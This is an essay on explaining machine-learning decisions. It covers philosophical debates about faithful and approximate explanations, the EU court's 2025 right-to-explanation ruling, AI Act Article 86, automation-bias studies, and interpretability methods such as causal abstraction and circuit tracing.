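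How-questions are different, because two systems can give the same answers by different steps. For example, there are at least two ways to work out 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy finishes each bracket before using it, computing 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The other removes the brackets from left to right and adjusts the signs, computing 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after reading the 3, a network that follows the first strategy should hold −1, while one that follows the second should hold 6. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information off activations, on networks that could do such sums, and the readings fitted the left-to-right strategy better.

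Ayonrinde and Jaburi have names for the two kinds of match. An account of either strategy would be behaviourally faithful to these networks, because it predicts the same outputs. Only an account that also matches the networks' own steps is explanatorily faithful. (How researchers test for this is a subject in itself.)

Zednik's pairing of people with questions is a useful first guess, but one group may need to ask another group's question. If birthplace and postcode are correlated in a lender's applications, as heritage and postcode were in the parole example, a regulator who suspects discrimination will have to ask a question Zednik pairs with developers.

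### Must an explanation be true?

Most people who ask about a large network will get a simplified answer, which is usually false in places. Páez thinks such an answer should not count as an explanation, because a scientific explanation has to be true, a requirement philosophers call factivity. Every output has causes, but Páez finds it trivial to call them its explanation whether or not anybody knows them. People want a true description of the causes, and Páez argues that they often can't have one for opaque networks.

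Páez argues that nobody can make sense of a learned system's weights in terms of the original inputs, because the effect of each input depends on all the others over many layers. Many different settings of the weights would also perform equally well, and Páez holds that nobody can verify which of them produced a given output.

The second reason is weak because a developer can read the weights the network is using, even if the training data is compatible with many other sets. The first reason is more serious, but a true description is possible, because the computational trace is one. People still lack a true description that they can understand.

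Páez accepts the use of a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that approximates the original, if it is "true enough" for people's purposes and they can work with it successfully. He prefers to call the result understanding rather than explanation. His earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that explanations exist to make models understandable to the people concerned.

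Rudin is much less tolerant of surrogates when important decisions are at stake, and argues that approximate explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, so nobody can rely on any particular explanation it gives.

A surrogate can also match the outputs and still describe the wrong process. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool's scores with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age, criminal record and other factors that correlate with race. A model that includes race could then predict the scores fairly well and still misdescribe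 how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin would call such a model a "summary of predictions", and would prefer courts to use a model that people can read. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

This is good advice where a readable model does the job equally well, but it doesn't help with language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. The argument about perfect matches applies only to surrogates that stand in for a whole model. An explanation of a single decision, such as that an applicant would have got her loan with one fewer missed payment, can be exactly true even though nobody could use it to replace the lender's system.

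*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends approximate explanations. Fleisher accepts that a tool like LIME computes something different from the network it describes and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that respectable scientific models also differ from what they describe and still help people understand it. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by falsely assuming that its molecules never attract one another. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually.

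Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and gives three signs that distinguish them from mistakes. They make a model simple enough to follow, they mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to an obviously false value such as zero, and they direct attention to the causal pattern that people care about. LIME's explanations can do all three. When LIME was used to explain a classifier that told wolves from huskies, it greyed out the animal and left the snow visible. The classifier had learned that wolves appear in snowy photographs. It did not compute its output with LIME's simple sum, but that hardly mattered to a developer deciding whether to trust it.

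Part of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Páez and Fleisher both think that people can learn from a surrogate that is false in places, but they disagree about whether to call what it gives them an explanation. Fleisher and Rudin disagree about more than terminology, but Fleisher argues only that approximate explanations can succeed in principle, not that LIME's explanations are usually good, and admits that successful uses may be rare at the moment. LIME and SHAP sometimes rank different factors as most important for the same decision.

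### When a simplification misleads

An explanation can be partly false and still be good, as the ideal gas law is. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares the law with a model that the Dutch health institute used in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. People used the model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and this assumption put too much of the blame on farms.

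The gas law ignores forces between molecules, but at low pressure and high temperature these forces have almost no effect on the quantities it relates. Physicists can check this by adding terms for the forces, which barely change the answer. Sullivan draws on the view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome, and suggests corresponding tests for explanations of networks. One test is whether the explanation gives the same output as the network for every input. Another is whether the network's decision stays the same when someone removes everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP do not reliably meet either standard. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time, and researchers have made both tools hide the factor that mattered most.

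Applied strictly, however, this rule would also exclude the bat model, because a population's size and way of reproducing do affect how it evolves. The model leaves them out because its users want to know whether sharing can be beneficial in the long run. The rule should therefore say that an idealisation may distort what makes no difference *to the question people are using it to answer*. The race rule for COMPAS would be good enough for someone who only wanted to forecast how many people in each group will get high scores. It would mislead a defendant who asked what the tool had counted against him, because it may be wrong about that.

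It also matters whether people know where the distortion lies. Suppose a lender's formula stops counting missed payments after the second:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments, up to two)

An applicant who earns 35,000 and has missed five payments scores 7 − 6 = 1, and the pass mark is 4. LIME tests small changes to an application. He would still score 1 with three or four missed payments, so LIME could report that missed payments hardly mattered. But with only one, he would have scored 4 and got the loan. The report is accurate for small changes, and a developer who knows how LIME works will read it that way. The applicant will probably conclude that the lender doesn't mind missed payments. As Sullivan points out, the gas law succeeds partly because the people who use it know where it is inaccurate, but borrowers don't know this about LIME unless someone tells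 them.

### Precise enough for what?

Even stating the lender's original formula requires choosing how precisely to give the weights. Suppose training had produced weights of 1.998 and −3.001, and the lender rounded them to 2 and −3. The applicant who earned 35,000 and had missed two payments scores 0.991 with the exact weights and 1 with the rounded ones, so the rounded formula explains her refusal well. But it also implies that she would have got the loan with an income of 50,000, since 10 − 6 = 4. The exact weights give 9.990 − 6.002 = 3.988, so the lender would still have refused her.

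Judging an explanation of a large network involves many more choices than judging one of a smaller system. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that some interpretations capture a model's behaviour better than others, or cover only part of what it does. Because networks compute with continuous numbers, researchers can measure the distance between an interpretation and the network, but they must decide which distance to measure and how small it has to be. They also have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

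Two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, includes tests of circuits, which are the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a task. It compares the performance of circuits of different sizes with that of the whole network, where 1 means an exact match, and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under this curve, where higher is better. Another is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. If one method's circuits reach 1 at every size and another's reach 1.2, because they leave out parts of the network that hold back its performance, the second method does better on the first score (1.2 against 1) but worse on the other (0.2 against 0).

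Which score to use depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to find the parts that promote an answer has reason to use the area under the curve, whereas someone who wants to know what the whole network does should use the gap. This doesn't make the standard arbitrary, because once they have chosen a score, which method did better depends on the network and not on anyone's preference. Similarly, a lender can decide whether to promise applicants an exact figure, but 3.988 is less than 4 whatever the lender decides.

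The choice of measure can become arbitrary if the purpose is too vague to favour any of them. "Understanding the model" is one such purpose, and researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a field divided into approaches that make different trade-offs between completeness, the resources they need and the range of cases they apply to. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether a network's behaviour has a single mechanistic explanation, recommends that researchers state the practical goals of their explanations. Doing so before they see the results would help, since a team that picks its score afterwards can pick the one that favours its own circuit.

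## What explanation is owed to the people a decision affects?

Explanations served practical purposes in law long before machine learning. Judges give reasons for their rulings, government agencies give reasons for their decisions, and doctors must explain an operation before a patient can validly consent to it. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) ask what giving reasons achieves, and whether software that explains a machine's decisions to the people they affect could achieve the same. They conclude that such software mostly can't, and that a legal right to these explanations could sometimes do people more harm than good. In February 2025, the EU's highest court nevertheless recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a dispute over a phone contract.

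### Why judges and officials give reasons

In law, giving reasons for a decision includes explaining it, by naming the main factors that led to it, and justifying it, by arguing that it was right. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that giving reasons serves four purposes.

The most basic purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision. An official who knows she may have to write down her reasons works more slowly and carefully, and leans towards decisions she could defend. This can happen even if nobody asks to see the reasons. A reason also usually applies beyond the case at hand. A judge who rejects a claim because it arrived late has more or less accepted a rule about late claims, and the next claimant can hold her to it.

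Reasons also help people challenge a decision. Someone who knows why an agency stopped her benefits can prepare a reply, estimate her chances on appeal, and give the appeal court a record to examine. Lawyers treat this as part of due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it interferes with important rights.

Giving reasons shows respect, even when no appeal is possible. A supreme court explains its rulings because the people who must obey them are entitled to judge and criticise them. Giving reasons also strengthens the authority of whoever gives them. People accept a decision more readily when they can see a rational basis for it, and they learn what to expect next time.

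Jurors are an exception, since they give no reasons for a verdict. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that jurors must deliberate with one another instead, which also restrains their judgment. The researchers take this as evidence that the law requires reasons mainly to keep human discretion in check.

### Can software give reasons in this sense?

If the purpose of giving reasons is to make the decision-maker more careful, replacing a human with a model removes much of the point. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a longer paper by the same three researchers, argues that a model has no reputation to protect and does not think about the consequences of its predictions. The prospect of having to explain a decision therefore can't make it more careful.

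However, people still choose the model. A lender that must tell applicants how much each missed payment counted has a reason to check, before adopting the model, that missed payments predict default. Having to explain decisions therefore puts pressure on the people who choose the model rather than on someone deciding each case. This preserves some of the benefit, but not the second look that a conscientious official gives an unusual application.

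Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also question whether a machine-generated explanation can acknowledge anyone's agency. That depends largely on whether an employee has read the explanation and will answer for it. If so, one person is accounting to another, even though software supplied the facts. If nobody at the company has read it, the applicant has received information without anyone addressing her.

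They think explanation tools also do little for due process, because the tools don't produce what lawyers would count as an explanation. For example, a list of factors with numerical weights contains no rule that someone could dispute and no argument that the rule is fair.

They expect the tools to serve only one purpose very well, strengthening authority, and this worries them most. An explanation can make people trust a system without making it more trustworthy, and language models can produce persuasive text on request. *Lost in Translation* quotes an earlier warning by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a right to explanation might at worst be "something that fobs off data subjects with a remedy of little practical use". Something similar had already happened to a customer in Vienna.

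### Ten euros a month

The customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment.

The agency went to court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score. The agency told her nothing more, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then challenged the council's decision in court.

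The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on for 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" couldn't account for that result, though it sounds fair and is easy to understand. The court referred the question of what the agency owed her to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

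Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

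Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to know that such decision-making exists and what consequences it may have, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from recital 71, in the regulation's preamble. Commentators had long debated whether the right existed.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents in the regulation's other languages differ. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean something like "useful", the Romanian one "relevant" and the Spanish and Polish ones "important", while the English and German words also suggest that a person can understand the information. The judges decided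 that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They then reasoned from the purpose of the rule, since people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The organisation must explain to the customer, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it *actually applied*. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step of the computation. The organisation also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated.

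An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. It suggested that a national court could find it enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, if she had applied for a loan with two missed payments, the lender could tell her that she would have got it with one.

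Any organisation can produce such a statement, even for an enormous network, by running the system again with one fact altered. This weakens the claim, made by Wasserman Rozen and colleagues two years before the judgment, that explanation tools can't produce what the law calls an explanation. But it is less clear that such a statement describes the "principles actually applied". If CK were told that a different address would have got her the contract, she would know that her address counted against her, but not whether this was because her neighbours often default or because the address served as a stand-in for nationality. Under the judgment, she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the agency used them, but the release has no legal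 force.

The Court of Justice held that an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

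The ruling therefore gives CK a right to a true explanation, but not the means to confirm its truth herself. She can check her personal data and demand that the agency explain the discrepancy between the good score it reported and the refusal. For the rest, she may have to rely on an authority or a judge with access to information she has not seen.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If Herbert, the personnel manager, reads a system's ranking and then decides for himself to reject April, she probably can't rely on Article 22. The EU's AI Act, a separate law that came into force in 2024, fills part of this gap.

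Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The organisation must have made the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system, so the right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, with one category excepted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include systems used in employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services.

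April could therefore ask Herbert's company what part the ranking played and what the decision was based on. The second answer might include reasons of Herbert's own that had nothing to do with the system. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would use the GDPR.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86. It also argues that an explanation should allow people to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, because otherwise they can't use their right to complain. The first argument is persuasive, since both laws aim to let people act on what they learn. The second goes beyond what Article 86's wording clearly provides, because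 a company could truthfully describe the main elements of a decision without discussing how anyone checked the training data.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is unclear. The EU published amendments to the Act in July 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but delayed the core rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delayed rules are in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates on EUR-Lex does not postpone it. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026.

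Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules. Under the amendments, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use in December 2026 was on the market before the 2027 date, so a company that keeps its old hiring software unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A court could read these provisions differently.

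### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

If a clerk turns down a customer, the customer can't use Article 15(1)(h) to find out how the clerk reasoned. The law therefore requires more explanation for automated decisions than for human ones, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

Zerilli thinks that explanations of networks need be no better than those officials give. Zerilli and several colleagues have argued that people tend to apply a double standard. Human decision-makers also put their reasons together afterwards. Buijsman recounts Alex John London's medical version of the argument. Doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they worked. If a hospital rejects an accurate system for a less accurate one that it can explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London sees no reason to accept that harm for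 the sake of a standard that medicine has never met.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, and defend asking more of algorithms than of people in some situations. The account of reason-giving in law supports them in one respect. Having to state reasons constrains a loan officer even when those reasons don't accurately describe why she decided as she did. If nothing similar constrains a model, an inaccurate explanation of its output lacks that value, so accuracy matters more. A single system may also decide for every applicant in a country, whereas someone who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another branch.

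A lender can also rerun a model in a moment with one missed payment removed from the application, to see whether the decision changes. The lender can't run the same test on a loan officer, who would remember the first meeting. It seems reasonable to ask for information that is this easy to obtain, even if nobody could supply it about a loan officer's decision.

Defenders of a single standard can reply that this is a reason to test systems, not to explain individual decisions. Buijsman also reports Maya Krishnan's argument that comparing a system's results across groups is enough to find discrimination, and that engineers can correct it without making the model explainable. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma would add that a reliable system has to do more than score well on a test. If a system rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces, experts could reject it whatever its measured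 accuracy, because they know that faces are no guide to criminality.

Testing works well for finding patterns across many people, but it can miss a mistake about one person. If an agency has recorded CK's address wrongly, its results for women, or for Vienna, may still look fair. She is the person most likely to notice the error, but she can do so only if she learns that the address mattered.

London's argument is strongest where requiring an explanation reduces accuracy. Buijsman reports that studies have not found a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and telling a customer what would have changed her result requires no change to the model. The case of jurors also suggests that comparing "people" with "machines" is too coarse. The law requires much more explanation from a judge than from a juror, because jurors are subject to other checks. By the same reasoning, people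 might be owed less explanation when experts have tested a system thoroughly and its decisions are easy to reverse than when nobody has audited it.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

The right to contest a decision and the practice of keeping a human in charge both depend on people being able to recognise a wrong output. Experiments on how people use automated advice give reason to doubt that they can.

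Yin and colleagues (2019), whose results Buijsman describes, told some participants that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent, a difference of only 6 points. Halfway through, participants saw how accurate the model had actually been. Those who saw a record of 55 per cent then agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time, and those who saw a perfect record agreed 85 to 90 per cent of the time. People responded to this evidence, but they still followed a nearly random model far too often and overruled a perfect one at least a tenth of the time.

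Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) used a game with financial risks and found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. People followed the advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, and this sometimes harmed others. Expertise does not reliably help. In the experiment with 181 recruiters, those with more experience did better than the others when the system was 75 per cent accurate, but worse when it was 85 per cent accurate. They were more likely to think independently, which helped only when the system was often wrong.

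These experiments varied how accurate the system was or what people believed about it, but not whether they received an explanation. They show that people need help deciding when to trust a system, but not that explanations provide that help. An explanation might prompt someone to look again at a doubtful output or, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear, give her another reason to defer to it.

Páez reports an experiment in which knowing what would have changed a system's advice did not help people identify the deciding factor. This is more direct evidence about the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that such explanations will teach customers how a scoring system works. They may still be useful for a narrower purpose. If CK learns that a different address would have got her the contract, she can check whether the agency has the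 right one without understanding the system.

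## How can an explanation be checked against what the system did?

Unlike CK, researchers who have a network's weights and activations can test an explanation for themselves. They can compare it with the network's intermediate steps, or change one of those steps and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Such tests have ruled out some plausible explanations of what language models do, but they have also been surprisingly easy to pass.

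Behavioural faithfulness requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. Both kinds of faithfulness are judged on a chosen set of inputs, so an explanation of how a network adds two-digit numbers may be faithful for those numbers but not for longer ones.

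### Two accounts of one small network

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. One researcher says that h1 means "a or b", h2 means "a and b", and the network outputs 1 when "or" holds and "and" doesn't. Another says that h1 counts the ones, h2 indicates whether both inputs are 1, and the network subtracts twice h2 from the count. Both accounts give the right output in all four rows, so both are behaviourally faithful.

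The 2 in the last row does not by itself show that h1 is counting, because a researcher who favours "or" can reply that 1 and 2 both mean "yes", much as a range of voltages all count as "on" in a computer chip. Settling the matter requires an intervention. Suppose we run the network on (1, 1) but replace h1 with 1, the value it has on (1, 0), and leave h2 at 1. On the "or" account, the output should still be 0, because "a or b" is true of both inputs. On the counting account, it should be 1 − 2 = −1, which is what the network gives.

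There are sixteen such swaps of h1, since each of the four inputs can receive the value from any of the four. The counting account predicts the result of all sixteen, while the "or" account predicts only ten.

This verdict assumes that the exact output matters. Suppose the network is part of a program that treats any output above 0.5 as "yes" and everything else as "no". Then −1 and 0 both count as "no", so the "or" account also gets all sixteen right. The accounts no longer conflict, because "at least one" is a coarser way of reporting the count. It is worth checking whether two explanations disagree at the level of precision people care about before asking which one is faithful.

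### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues turn this kind of test into a general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). For them, an explanation consists of a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "count" and "both", and a mapping from activations to the values of those variables.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, someone changes the network's activations, runs the network, and translates the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the other, they translate first, make the corresponding change to the algorithm's variables, and run the algorithm. If the results ever differ, the algorithm doesn't accurately describe how one step leads to the next.

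An interchange intervention replaces an internal state with the state from another input, as with h1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts. The "or" account scored 10/16 (62.5 per cent). Researchers can't try every pair of inputs in a large network, so they estimate the accuracy from a random sample. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that, by definition, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or isn't, whereas the score allows for degrees.

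In real networks, a variable rarely has its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds x + y and another holds x − y. If x = 3 and y = 1, their activations are 4 and 2, and x is half their sum. To change x to 5 without changing y, a researcher has to change both activations, to 6 and 4.

Geiger and colleagues find such combinations with a method called distributed alignment search. It rotates the network's activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and rotates them back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, prompted to answer whether a price lay between two limits. Its activations matched algorithms with two yes-or-no variables, such as whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

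### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Distributed alignment search needs a candidate algorithm before it can start. Circuit tracing, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, helps find one. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin".

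The system could have reached "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" go together, without using the state. Both accounts predict the same answer.

The neurons of a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the layers that contain most of the neurons. Like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, the substitute consists of components that researchers can label. It has about 30 million of these components, called features, which can be labeled by looking at the texts that activate them. A model with this substitute in place is called a replacement model, and on its own it is a rough copy of the original. In a companion study of a smaller model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original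 only about half the time.

For each prompt, the researchers correct the substitute model by adding back the difference between its results and the original's. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the researchers can work out how much each feature contributed to the next. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The diagram also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

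A diagram of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and put in the California features that a similar prompt about Oakland had activated, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when they didn't represent an American state.

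If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have changed the answer. The result therefore rules out memorisation as the full explanation, but the direct route may still have contributed to the original answer alongside the two-step route. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) reports that Arora and colleagues, using a different method, found small sets of ordinary neurons that encode the intermediate steps from city to state to capital, and could change the answer by altering them.

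Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When a trace is unsuccessful, people have no explanation to check, though the model may still have used a comprehensible mechanism.

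A swap can also change the output as predicted, but through steps that played no part in the original answer. Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that this can happen when the new values activate a dormant pathway, one that carries nothing when the network runs normally. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what produced a particular output. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind such claims, including that their intervention activates no dormant pathway and that their circuit contains every pathway that matters.

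### 45,543 explanations

The Dallas test compared two explanations, and one failed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, examines what happens when researchers check every candidate explanation, which is possible only for tiny networks. The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and looked for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR.

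They searched in two directions, matching the field's two main approaches. First they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that the gates fitted together and matched the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

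The other search began with the algorithm. XOR can be computed by many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and the researchers counted 56 that were simple enough for a network of this depth. They took two of these and looked for places in the network that behaved like the formula's intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. Both formulas passed with a perfect score, and the researchers found 159 different ways to fit them to the network in total.

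Most of these explanations are incompatible because they give different accounts of which steps the network takes or where it takes them. "At least one" and "the count", by contrast, can both be true. The XOR network is not unusual in having many explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that experiment had exactly one.

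However, when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added task, up to four. A network that performs more tasks may have less room for redundant circuits, so the problem of multiple explanations could be smaller in language models, which perform many. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models needs to show why it would.

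*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates one source of the problem with an even smaller network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is removed, the other still produces every correct answer. A researcher who tests circuits by removal will find that three explanations pass: A produces the output, B produces it, or both do. Preferring the simplest explanation only narrows the choice to A or B, and because the two units are interchangeable, no explanatory virtue can decide between them.

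An interchange intervention can test whether the output depends on unit A, unit B, or both. If we give the network the input 0 but set A to the value it has when X is 1, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would still be 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that includes both units.

Language models contain similar duplicates. Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in one, units that take over a job when researchers switch off the units that normally do it. Such duplicates may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose them, whereas in the toy network it was obvious which swaps would separate the candidate explanations. The XOR results show that several explanations may remain possible even after perfect scores on every swap.

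### Networks that learned nothing

An explanation in Geiger's sense includes a mapping from activations to variables, and so far the mappings have been simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that performs it, under the version of the definition that researchers use in practice.

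The proof assumes that every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. Roughly, the proof works because a pattern of activations identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can use it to compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the mapping can produce a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the required answer, so the mapping is doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

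Researchers can also find such mappings by training, including for networks that the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to match a candidate algorithm to language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in both halves of the sentence.

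Only the larger models had learned the task. But with a complicated mapping, the algorithm reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, which had random weights. These untrained models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm to do it.

The result resembles an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle held that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then a rock or a wall implements almost any program. The usual reply was that a real computer must also respond correctly when its states change, and a wall doesn't. Interchange interventions test whether a system responds correctly to such changes, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of the argument, one that survives this reply.

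The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as the rotations of distributed alignment search. With these, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm well only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But a rotation can find only information that the network stores in a simple, linear form, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Allowing only simple mappings therefore risks missing algorithms that the network uses, though allowing complicated ones risks finding algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow, and recommend choosing case by case.

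One precaution is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy collapsed. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from examples and apply it to unseen cases. A mapping that also works on new names, cities or prices is much better evidence for an explanation.

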